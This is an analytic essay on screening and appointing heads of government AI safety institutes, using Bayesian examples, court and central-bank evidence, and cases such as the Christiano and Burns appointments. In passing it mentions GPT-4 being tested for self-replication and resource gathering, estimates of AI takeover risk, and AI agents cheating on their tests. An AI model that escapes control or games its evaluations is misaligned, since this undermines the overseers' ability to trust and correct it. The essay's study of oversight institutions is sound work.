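Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates share the appointer's safety preferences. In an interview, 45 of those 50 pass, but so do 30 of the other 50, because they can work out what the appointer wants to hear. A candidate who passes therefore has a 60 percent chance of sharing the preferences, up from 50 percent before the interview. If the appointer instead checks candidates' records, and 45 of the first group but only 10 of the second pass, that chance is about 82 percent.

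Both tools are equally good at recognizing candidates who share the appointer's preferences. Nearly all the improvement comes from passing fewer of the candidates who don't. If the interview passed every candidate who shared the appointer's preferences but still passed 60 percent of the others, the probability that a candidate who passed shared those preferences would rise only from 0.60 to about 0.63.

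| Result | If half of candidates share the preferences | If one in five do |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Passes interview | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Passes record check | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Passes both | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Fails interview | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Fails record check | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The pass rates are invented. The "passes both" row also assumes that errors in the record check and the interview are independent, which is optimistic, since a candidate who has spent years polishing a public record will probably interview well too. The right-hand column applies to an appointer who has unusual views or whose candidates mostly come from a community that thinks differently. Even after a candidate passes the record check, the chance that they share that appointer's safety preferences would be only slightly better than even, so the appointer would have reason to give the new director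 less discretion.

A failed interview is more informative than a pass. It lowers the probability that the candidate shares the appointer's safety preferences from 0.50 to 0.20, because few candidates who share them give wrong answers. So an interview is more useful for ruling candidates out than for choosing among those who remain.

### How well records predict conduct elsewhere

The suggestion that a record check lets through only a fifth of the wrong people is an assumption. Nobody has measured the share for heads of AI institutes, who are too few and too new, but political scientists and economists have measured something similar for judges and central bankers.

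In *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover (1989) set out to measure justices' views without using their votes. They collected editorials about each nominee, published between the nomination and the Senate's vote, from two newspapers with liberal editorial pages and two with conservative ones. Coders marked each paragraph as liberal, moderate, conservative or irrelevant. A nominee's score was the number of liberal paragraphs minus the number of conservative ones, divided by the total number of relevant paragraphs, so it ran from −1 to +1. For the justices from Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy, the scores correlated at 0.80 with how often each justice later voted for the liberal side in civil liberties cases.

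That is a strong result for a method that needs only a newspaper archive. If scores and votes both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.80 means that a nominee who scores on the liberal side of the median has about an 80 percent chance of also voting on the liberal side. In the example above, a check this accurate would pass 80 percent of the right candidates and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so a pass would raise the probability that a candidate is right from 0.50 to 0.80. The best evidence from another field would therefore support a figure close to the assumed 0.82.

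Predictions about candidates to lead AI institutes may be less reliable. *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein and Mershon, 1996) found that the same scores predicted votes much less well outside civil liberties. A candidate's views on AI takeover may likewise be a poor guide to how strict they would be about cyberattacks. Editorial writers also had a familiar left-right scale, and most nominees had spent decades in law or politics. Even so, they sometimes misjudged nominees badly. They took John Marshall Harlan for a liberal in 1955, but he became one of the leading conservatives on the Warren Court.

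People also change after they get the job. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2007) estimated each justice's position in every term from which justices voted together. Almost every justice since the 1930s had drifted left or right, and some changed direction more than once. A president could be fairly confident about how an appointee would vote in the early years, but much less so later on. Harry Blackmun and Warren Burger, both chosen by Richard Nixon, had the same newspaper score. Burger stayed conservative, while Blackmun was among the most liberal members of the court when he retired in 1994.

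Drift in preferences over decades matters little for directors who last a year or two. Justices have life tenure and can vote as they like, so their votes reveal their preferences. But a director whom the White House can remove within days may act on someone else's preferences from the start. The director's past record would then be a poor predictor of their conduct, even if it showed their own preferences perfectly.

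Central bankers are a closer match in one respect, because they too make technical judgments under uncertainty and must choose which mistake to risk. "Hawks" worry more about inflation and "doves" more about unemployment. Klodiana Istrefi's *In Fed Watchers' Eyes* (2019) uses newspaper reports to classify members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, covering 1960 to 2015. The labels matched the members' forecasts, dissenting votes and stated preferences on interest rates.

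Bordo and Istrefi (2023) found in *Perceived FOMC* that about 70 percent of FOMC members had a lasting reputation as a hawk or a dove. The rest switched sides or never acquired a clear label. Members who grew up amid high unemployment, as in the Great Depression, were more likely to be doves, and those who lived through high inflation early on were more likely to be hawks. The university where a member studied economics also mattered. An appointer can look up all of this before choosing.

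Many of these newspaper reports appeared when the member was already in office and giving speeches about interest rates, so the reports match the member's conduct partly because they describe it. The central bank evidence is therefore a weaker test of prediction than Segal and Cover's. But it does suggest that roughly three in ten people in such a job have no stable type for a screener to find.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

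The US center's first big staffing dispute was about how to read a candidate's record. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign if Christiano joined the new institute. The article relied on at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. They said that Commerce Secretary Raimondo wanted Christiano, and one alleged that officials had rushed the hiring through.

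Christiano had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should be a priority. VentureBeat reported that staff feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. The article did not say whether its sources worked at NIST or how many people had made the threat, so the size of the revolt is unclear.

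Raimondo went ahead in April and made Christiano head of AI safety, a post below the director's. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, particularly for capabilities that matter to national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had said on a podcast in 2023 that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover that ends with humans dead. He put the overall chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI at perhaps as much as 50-50. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which reposted an Ars Technica report, described critics' fear that such an appointment would encourage unscientific speculation at NIST.

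Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the choice. President Biden's executive order had told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He also sympathized with the staff, and hoped that Raimondo would reconsider if an appointment was going to drive away NIST's best scientists. The department defended the choice by pointing to Christiano's record. He had helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train modern chatbots. He had also started an early project to test frontier models from outside the companies that built them, and this project became the evaluation group METR.

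Kaushik and the department defended Christiano's competence, which the critics hardly disputed. The critics instead inferred from his beliefs and his friends that he would not test fairly. That inference is easier to judge if we consider the beliefs and the movement separately.

A high probability of catastrophe is a belief, so it affects *q* and not the ratio of *H* to *D*, but it can still change what a tester does. Suppose two people both have a ratio of 4:1 and hold a model back when *q* exceeds 0.20. Before any tests, one puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.05 and the other at 0.20. A test then gives a result that is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the first person's probability rises to 0.14 and the second's to 0.43, so the first releases the model and the second holds it back, even though they have the same preferences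 and have seen the same evidence. If the result were 30 times as likely from a dangerous model, their probabilities would rise to 0.61 and 0.88, and both would hold it back.

So an appointer has some reason to care about a candidate's beliefs, especially when the tests are weak. But Christiano's podcast figures were about where AI in general might lead over many years. A person can put the long-run danger at 50 percent and the danger from this month's model at 1 percent. He had also warned in writing that his numbers were rough guesses that changed from day to day.

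Longtermism, on the other hand, is partly a preference. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations as part of the harm will have a larger *H* for any risk of extinction, and so a lower threshold for holding back. A candidate's link to longtermism is therefore evidence about their safety preferences, though an appointer can infer little from it about lesser dangers such as cyberattacks, where future generations are not at stake. The evidence is also fairly weak, because people can be linked to a movement without agreeing with its doctrines, and people with the same link disagree about whether to build frontier models or stop others from building them.

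Neither the belief nor the movement shows that someone would rig a test or misreport a result. The person's earlier tests are better evidence. In 2023 OpenAI let Christiano's Alignment Research Center test early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the testers found it ineffective at this. They passed up an opportunity to frighten people, though one result proves little and GPT-4 may have been too weak for any tester to call it dangerous. The US center tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the UK institute in late 2024, so an inflated finding there would have had to get past British colleagues too.

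The size of *b* also depends on who the appointer is. Christiano's views were already public when Raimondo picked him, so she may have wanted somebody that strict, in which case *b* was small however much his views differed from those of his colleagues at NIST. Under her successor, Howard Lutnick, the same views may have amounted to a larger bias. Yet Christiano stayed on as head of safety until 2026 and is still a senior technical adviser to the center, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

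In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, part of a public series on AI safety in Toronto, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (transcript in Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hoped for much better and said that any number was a subjective opinion. Two months earlier, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to an Infobae report based on a Gizmodo article.

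This is at least as consistent with a person who follows the evidence as with what his critics said about him in 2024, since he pointed to AI agents that cheat on their tests and to a sudden acceleration of AI in mathematics that autumn. The lectures do provide some evidence of his preferences, because he also argued that the world should probably slow down now. That is a judgment about which sacrifices are worth making, and in 2024 an appointer would have learned more from his view on that than from any of his probability estimates.

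The episode also shows how much an appointer can miss by screening candidates on the words they use. "High risk" could mean 15 percent or 50 percent, so two candidates who use the phrase might disagree about most models. An interviewer should ask what percentage the candidate means, then what the candidate would do at half that percentage.

### Legal limits on selecting by opinion

An appointer may not always be allowed to ask about these preferences. In the United States, this depends mainly on whether the post is political. The Supreme Court ruled in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that governments generally can't dismiss employees for their party affiliation, except in policymaking posts. In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), a newly appointed Democratic public defender in New York had tried to dismiss two Republican assistants. The Court sided with the assistants and refined the exception. The government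 must show that party affiliation is "an appropriate requirement for the effective performance" of the job, and a label such as "policymaker" is not enough.

*Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the protection against dismissal to cover hiring, promotion and transfer. The governor of Illinois had frozen state hiring and let his own office approve exceptions, which allegedly went to people with Republican connections. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a state may not fill low-level jobs on the basis of party connections.

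No court has applied these cases to an AI institute. The director of the US center would probably fall under the exception, since the director speaks for the administration to companies and foreign governments. The protection is more likely to cover the director's subordinates, who design and run the tests. VentureBeat called Christiano's position "crucial, though non-political".

All three cases were about party politics. A court would probably let an appointer ask candidates for any post what evidence would justify a warning, because the question is about how they would do the job. Asking whether a candidate belongs to the effective altruism movement, or gave money to a politician who wants to regulate AI, would be much riskier, because the First Amendment protects association as well as speech. The two kinds of question will become harder to tell apart if views on AI safety come to follow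 party lines.

The Trump administration tested the limits of what a government can ask applicants for career jobs. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central HR agency, added four essay questions to applications for most federal vacancies. One asked how applicants would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" and which of those orders and priorities they found significant. After critics objected, OPM warned hiring managers in June not to use the answers as an "ideological litmus test" (Government Executive, 2025).

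Three unions sued that November. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, they relied on *Elrod*, *Branti* and *Rutan* and argued that the question forced applicants to either profess support for the president's agenda or risk losing the job. OPM replied that the question was optional and that political beliefs could not decide who got hired.

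On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Boston blocked the question while the case continues. He found that the unions would probably show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in the political beliefs of applicants for civil service jobs (Raymond, *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*). Agencies had put the question in over 70,000 job postings, including ones for a crane operator and a courier of nuclear materials. A crane operator's favorite executive order seems irrelevant to the job, which made this case easier than one about a senior AI tester would be.

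In his order, O'Toole declined to stop agencies from considering answers they had already collected, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*. At least 38 advertisements still carried the question four days after the ruling, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Defies Judge Over ‘Loyalty’ Test for New Goons*. In early December, the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Trump's political loyalty tests aren't just wrong, they're illegal* (2026) still described the practice as blocked. It also discussed newer allegations, which the State Department denies, that officials had asked career diplomats how they voted.

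An administration that can't screen career staff by opinion before hiring them may find it easier to remove them afterwards. The Schedule Policy/Career rule, in force since March 2026, lets the government reclassify "policy-influencing" career posts so that they lose the usual protections against dismissal. OPM says that agencies will still fill these posts on a nonpartisan basis and that the rule forbids loyalty tests. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* argues that the rule lets the president fire career staff for lack of personal loyalty. It also says that an executive order of June 3, 2026 reclassified thousands of positions. A tester in such a post could pass a lawful, neutral hiring process and still have good reason to keep quiet about a worrying result.

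In Britain, the main limit on screening candidates by opinion is the rule that civil service competitions must select on merit. A panel can treat judgment about risk as part of merit, and can ask every candidate to assess the same hypothetical AI model. It can't mark a candidate down for disagreeing with the minister, because civil servants have to serve governments of any party. A minister who wants a strict or a lenient director can get around this rule by appointing someone directly.

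Equality law may set another limit. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), under earlier rules, an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change and a duty to act on it could qualify. A sincere belief that AI endangers humanity, and that people must change how they live or work because of it, looks rather similar. If a tribunal agreed, a department could be breaking the law by rejecting a candidate simply for holding that belief. Rejecting the same candidate for a poor answer about a particular test result would carry much less legal risk.

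## How a candidate can show safety preferences credibly

A candidate can tell a minister, "I would hold back a model with a one-in-five chance of being dangerous." That may be true, but someone who only wants the job can say it too. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them. To be believed, a candidate has to do something that a person with other preferences would not find worthwhile.

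### When a sacrifice separates candidates

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains the logic of credible signals using education. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but able people find studying easier. If employers pay graduates more and the degree is hard enough, only able people will find it worth the effort. Employers can then use the degree to identify able applicants, even if it teaches nothing useful.

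The same reasoning can be applied to an AI institute, although Spence did not write about public appointments. Suppose that one candidate sincerely cares about safety and another is an opportunist who will say whatever gets the job. Write *V*ₛ for what the post is worth to the sincere candidate, *V*ₒ for what it is worth to the opportunist, and *C* for the cost of some sacrifice that the appointer can see. The sacrifice separates them if

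*V*ₒ < *C* < *V*ₛ.

Suppose the post is worth $3 million to the sincere candidate, counting salary, influence and the satisfaction of preventing harm, and $1 million to the opportunist. Taking it requires giving up $2 million of company shares. The sincere candidate would still gain $1 million and accepts, while the opportunist would lose $1 million and declines. Any sacrifice between $1 million and $3 million would lead only the sincere candidate to accept, so the appointer has no reason to require one much above $1 million.

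The signal fails if the opportunist also expects an industry job afterwards, worth $2.5 million, as a reward for being easy to deal with. The post is then worth $3.5 million to the opportunist, so a sacrifice would deter the sincere candidate before it deterred the opportunist. Banning such jobs lowers that value back to $1 million, and a sacrifice can again separate the two.

| Opportunist's later industry job | Post's value to the opportunist | Post's value to the sincere candidate | Sacrifices that separate them |
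|---|---|---|---|
| None expected | $1m | $3m | $1m to $3m |
| Worth $2.5m | $3.5m | $3m | None |
| Delayed, so worth only $1.5m | $2.5m | $3m | $2.5m to $3m |
| Barred | $1m | $3m | $1m to $3m |

A waiting period may therefore help but not be enough. In the third row, the opportunist would willingly give up $2 million, and only a sacrifice of more than $2.5 million would work.

The example assumes that the sincere candidate doesn't expect an industry job, which may be wrong, since AI companies employ many people who worry about safety. If both candidates expected the same $2.5 million job, the post would be worth $5.5 million to the sincere candidate and $3.5 million to the opportunist, so a sacrifice of $4 million would still separate them. Later jobs ruin the signal only if they are worth much more to the opportunist than to the sincere candidate. They will be if companies reward leniency,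 and there is some evidence from other fields on whether employers do.

### What giving up money shows

The sacrifice only shows how much someone wants the post, and some people want it for reasons unrelated to safety. A third kind of candidate might value the post at $4 million because it comes with access to presidents and chief executives, and would also give up $2 million to get it. If 40 of 100 candidates are sincere, 40 are opportunists and 20 are ambitious in this way, 60 will make the sacrifice, and 40 of those will be sincere. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sacrifice raises the appointer's confidence that a candidate is sincere from 40 percent to 67 percent, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

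An appointer who sees a candidate give up a fortune to run an institute learns that the candidate has strong convictions, but still has to find out what they are. Someone who believes that needless delay leads to deaths, because AI will speed up medicine, might make that sacrifice to ensure the institute didn't cause such delay.

How much a candidate loses depends on how they part with their shares. An employee who forfeits $2 million of unvested shares loses the full amount, while an official who sells $2 million of shares at the market price loses only what the shares would have gained later. US tax law even lets officials who must sell to comply with ethics rules postpone the capital gains tax. The candidate's wealth also matters, because $2 million is a small part of some AI researchers' savings and more than others will ever have. A professor or civil servant with no shares can't show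 their preferences this way, so an appointer shouldn't hold that against them.

Giving up shares is worthwhile even if it proves nothing about a candidate's character, because it changes the director's incentives. In the earlier arithmetic, a director who issues a warning can lose an amount *k*, and owning shares in the company concerned increases *k*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith planned to stay financially comfortable even if Anthropic's shares lost value, but acknowledged a continuing risk of distorted incentives. A commenter replied that someone evaluating a model should not stand to lose huge sums by finding it unsafe, advice that applies whether or not the evaluator is sincere.

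### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the US center, then called CAISI. Burns had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, including work on how people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves. He had reportedly given up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country for the job. Chris Fall replaced him within days.

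Burns held the job for four days. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), a policy newsletter, attributed his removal to both his ties to the company and a lack of internal vetting.

The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported a milder version, in which the Commerce Department picked Burns and then settled on Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". Mitchell quoted no objection from the White House. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed this, presumably because Burns had never held the post.

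Both accounts may be partly true, since people often start work before their paperwork is complete. They differ on who changed the decision, and why. Most later coverage has followed the Post. ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the director "was hired and then fired within days", and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Burns among the testing chiefs the administration had lost. This is weak corroboration, because later articles may be repeating the Post. But the Post's version at least explains the hurry, while the department gave no reason for wanting a different direction four days after the director started.

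The White House had a reason to care about Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk. At one point the White House had considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Relations between the White House and Anthropic were improving slightly by mid-April. An official told the Associated Press on April 17 that the White House chief of staff would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss the company's new Mythos model (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Trump said afterwards that a deal with the Pentagon was "possible". So Burns lost the job while the White House was bargaining with his former employer, when an Anthropic researcher leading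 the testing center would have been conspicuous.

The shares may have been worth a lot. That same week, some secondary markets valued Anthropic at up to $1 trillion, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which would make one millionth of the company worth $1 million. The public offering in November valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the same holding would have gained about $500,000, ignoring dilution from new shares.

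The best-known critic of the removal was Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy as an adviser in the White House science office. His criticism is more persuasive than the same criticism from a Democrat, because he risked losing friends in the administration. In June he joined OpenAI to lead a team working on its frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. He may therefore have had an interest in former lab employees being welcome in government, though he had also often criticized the AI industry.

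### What the White House was screening for

A conflict of interest is the most respectable explanation. If Burns had given up the shares, he had little money at stake, but he might still have favored former colleagues. To prevent this, US ethics rules normally keep officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year. That is a minor problem in most jobs, but the center tests models from only a handful of leading companies, so its director would have had to stand aside from some of its most important work. That would have been a good reason not to choose Burns, but the department must have known about the problem when it chose him, since his CV would have listed his latest employer.

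The White House seems less likely to have been screening for safety preferences. It could have learned how strict Burns would be by reading his papers or asking him about a hypothetical model, but by the Post's account, the name of one employer, Anthropic, was enough. The White House may still have used that name as a rough guide to strictness. Valerie Wirtschafter, a guest on Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*, thought the White House saw Anthropic, compared with its competitors, as "a little more risk minded" or as linked with the Biden administration.

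Wirtschafter's other examples were about politics. Amodei had stayed away from Trump's inauguration. Anthropic had opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws and donated to political groups that did the same. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had accused it of being woke and of using fear to get regulations that suited it. Loyalty therefore seems the most likely explanation for what happened to Burns. It fits both the choice of Fall, who had already served Trump, and the reported objection to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, where Burns had also worked.

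If so, the sacrifice didn't address the White House's concern. Giving up shares can ease a worry about money, and perhaps show conviction, but it can't show loyalty to a president. It might even have counted against Burns, because a suspicious official may see someone who gives up a fortune to test AI models as the sort of believer that Anthropic hires.

In this case, the Commerce Department could see the candidate's sacrifice and liked the candidate, but the White House could overrule the department. Descriptions of costly signals usually assume a single appointer.

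The next candidate will have noticed this and will consider the chance of losing the job. A candidate who gives up *C* before starting, and keeps the job with probability *r*, gains only if *rV*ₛ > *C*. With the figures used above, the sincere candidate needs a better than two-in-three chance of keeping the post. If that chance falls to one in two, the expected value of the post drops to $1.5 million and the sincere candidate turns it down. The opportunist declines either way, so the added risk deters only the candidate the government wanted. The government could avoid this fairly easily by getting the White House's agreement before asking the candidate to part with shares.

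### Four kinds of costly signal

Governments and AI companies also struggle to convince each other of their intentions. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on international relations research to sort the signals governments and companies can use into four kinds, based on when the sender bears the burden.

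Publishing the paper was itself fairly damaging for Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her about it. Within weeks, the board fired Altman, he returned, and Toner lost her seat.

The table applies the four kinds to would-be directors, which the CSET paper did not do.

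| Kind of signal | When the candidate pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if they break a public commitment | Announcing which test results would trigger a warning | People may forget, or not notice a breach |
| Sunk cost | In advance, whatever happens later | Forfeiting unvested shares | Mostly shows a desire for the post |
| Installment cost | Bit by bit, while in the post | Standing aside from a former employer's models | The appointer sees it only after the appointment |
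| Reducible cost | In advance, with a chance to earn it back | Taking a pay cut to join the government | A later industry salary can repay it |

Tying one's hands is the best of these for showing a safety preference, because the commitment is a greater burden for someone who lacks the preference. Suppose a candidate promises to hold back any model whose probability of danger, *q*, is above 0.20. A candidate who considers releasing a dangerous model four times as bad as holding back a safe one would do that anyway, and so loses nothing by promising. A candidate who considers the two errors equally bad will sooner or later face a model at *q* = 0.30. If each error counts as a loss of 1, holding the model back has an expected loss of 0.70 and releasing it 0.30, so keeping the promise adds 0.40 to this candidate's expected loss. The same logic applies in Spence's model of education, where a degree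 signals ability because abler students can earn it more easily.

But a director who regrets the promise can report a *q* of 0.15. A promise about something other people can see would be harder to escape. For example, a candidate could promise to write to the minister whenever a model completes a particular simulated cyberattack without help, or gives a novice a stated amount of help with a biological weapon.

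### Letters and resignations

Signing a public letter usually requires little sacrifice. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on building more powerful models. That doesn't make them insincere, but a statement that the leading developers and their critics can all sign won't help an appointer tell candidates apart.

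Signing an open letter is a more credible sign of concern about safety when the signer's employer might punish it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies called for the right to warn the public about risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity suggests they thought signing could harm their careers, but it also means that only the seven who gave their names can easily use the letter to impress an appointer.

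Resignation can cost far more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back the shares. This does not weaken the signal, because he expected to lose them when he decided. His refusal is also better evidence of safety preferences than giving up shares for a government post, since he did it to stay free to criticize OpenAI and had no prestigious job waiting.

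Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to interpret. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. But his post announcing the decision got more than 115 million views. It said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

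But Coxon had kept shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. At Stanford in November, Rob Reich, formerly of the US center, asked whether this hurt his credibility. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, and he agreed that it was "blood money". He had not disclosed how much he held. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that after several days of ridicule, he committed to donating the full value of the shares to unspecified AI safety organizations.

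The lost Anthropic shares were a sunk cost and count in Coxon's favor. The donation is so far only a promise, and even if made, it would be weaker evidence than an unprompted gift of the same size, because keeping the shares had by then become embarrassing. Coxon said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to a lab, so his resignation may turn out to be a reducible cost.

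Fame can also make up for some of what a candidate gives up. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, Wilcox (2026) said that the warning had looked spontaneous until reporters found that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Hiring help with the press doesn't change what he forfeited, but it makes it more plausible that he expected something in return, if only influence.

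Resigning publicly on principle shows a strong safety preference, but it also casts doubt on a candidate's loyalty. A minister who plans to overrule the director occasionally may admire the resignation and still not want to appoint the candidate, who might resign publicly again.

### Recusal and promises about future jobs

An official who recuses stands aside from decisions in which they have a personal interest. Recusal costs a candidate no money, but it reduces their influence, which matters most to someone who wanted the post in order to help a former employer. An offer to recuse is therefore a reasonable signal of impartiality between companies. It gives almost no information about strictness, because a director can be equally lenient, or equally harsh, with everyone.

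Recusal also creates a practical problem for the institute. If the director must stand aside from decisions about one leading developer, a deputy makes them, so the appointer needs to know the deputy's preferences too. A director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the past year would leave much of the job to someone else.

A promise never to return to industry would be a strong signal if candidates could make it binding. Without enforcement it isn't credible, because the director could only break it after leaving, when the appointer can do little about it. A contract could give the promise some force, for example by requiring the candidate to deposit $1.5 million and returning it after three years without an industry job. In the example above, a $2.5 million job would then be worth only $1 million to the opportunist, the post would be worth $2 million in total, and a sacrifice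 of between $2 million and $3 million would separate the candidates again.

Few civil servants could afford such a deposit, and courts may be reluctant to enforce limits on where people work. Legal cooling-off periods serve part of the same purpose, but they apply to every director, so accepting one reveals little about a particular candidate beyond a willingness to take the post on those terms.

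### Do later industry jobs change what officials do?

The argument for such restrictions depends on the assumption that officials are lenient with companies that might hire them. Two studies of US agencies tested this assumption and got different results.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) studies patent examiners, who decide whether to grant the applications that law firms file for inventors. Many examiners later join those firms. Examiners have little choice over which applications they get, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how examiners treated the firm that later hired them with how they treated other firms.

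Patent examiners granted roughly 10 to 20 percent more patents to their future employers. Much of this leniency also extended to other firms where they might have hoped to work, and it was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Friendship or a shared outlook don't easily explain this pattern, because neither would vary with the number of vacancies. The patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them less often.

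In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected as a share of investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

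On average, the lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher than those who didn't. A likely reason is that fighting a case hard shows a lawyer's skill, and firms want skilled lawyers even if they will be defending the other side. Some subgroups showed signs of leniency, so the prospect of a job may still have made some lawyers more lenient. It's also possible that able lawyers win more cases and get more job offers, in which case the prospect of a job needn't have changed anyone's behavior.

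The results are compatible if officials display whatever their future employers value. A law firm that files patents benefits from a friendly examiner, and a generous patent grant is hard to tell from a correct one. A firm that hires trial lawyers wants proof that those lawyers can win cases.

AI institutes probably have both kinds of job. A tester who breaks a model's safeguards shows a skill that AI companies pay for, much as an SEC lawyer does. A director decides how to word a finding and whether to take it to a minister, and leniency in those decisions is as hard to spot as a patent examiner's. If so, directors' later industry jobs are more worrying than those of their technical staff. This extrapolates from officials who could grant patents or bring lawsuits, and staff at an institute without legal power may have less to offer a future employer.

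The sacrifices in the table matter a little less when companies reward toughness. An opportunist who hopes for an industry job will then behave like a strict director while in office, so the appointer has less need to tell the two candidates apart.

### Where former leaders went

Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025 and has led its work on getting AI to nonprofits and other socially useful projects. A test like the one for patent examiners would check whether Anthropic got better terms than other companies in the testing agreements Kelly negotiated. There is very little to compare, because the center announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day and described them in the same words. No public evidence suggests Kelly favored Anthropic.

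Others have not gone to work for the developers. Ilott and Beaumont stayed in government, Reich returned to Stanford, and Elham Tabassi went to the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Christiano is an intermediate case because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Of the three former directors whose next employers are known, one went to a company that the institute tests. Three people are too few to estimate a rate, and the other two were career officials who had government jobs to go to. A researcher hired from industry, as Burns was, would have had fewer reasons to stay in government and more outside offers. An appointer choosing such a person should assume that the later job is part of the post's appeal, and take it into account when judging how much the candidate is sacrificing.

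## Why trust in a director changes how much authority is delegated

Suppose one minister is 60 percent sure that a new director shares the minister's safety preferences, while a second minister, who screened more carefully, is 82 percent sure. Most political scientists and economists would expect the second minister to let the director do more without asking. This is the ally principle, under which an appointer prefers an agent with similar preferences and gives such an agent more discretion. The principle rests on assumptions, some of which fit AI institutes badly.

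### The delegation model

Economists who study delegation usually work with a scale of options rather than just two, such as releasing a model or holding it back. Here *θ* (theta) is how dangerous an AI model is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The strictness of the response is *y*, where 0 might be a clean report and 1 the strongest possible warning. Only the director sees *θ*. The appointer wants *y* = *θ*, while a director with bias *b* wants *y* = *θ* + *b*. The appointer's loss is (*y* − *θ*)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

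Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) use the same assumptions in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* to study how two parties settle a dispute. Applying those assumptions to the head of an AI institute is an extrapolation.

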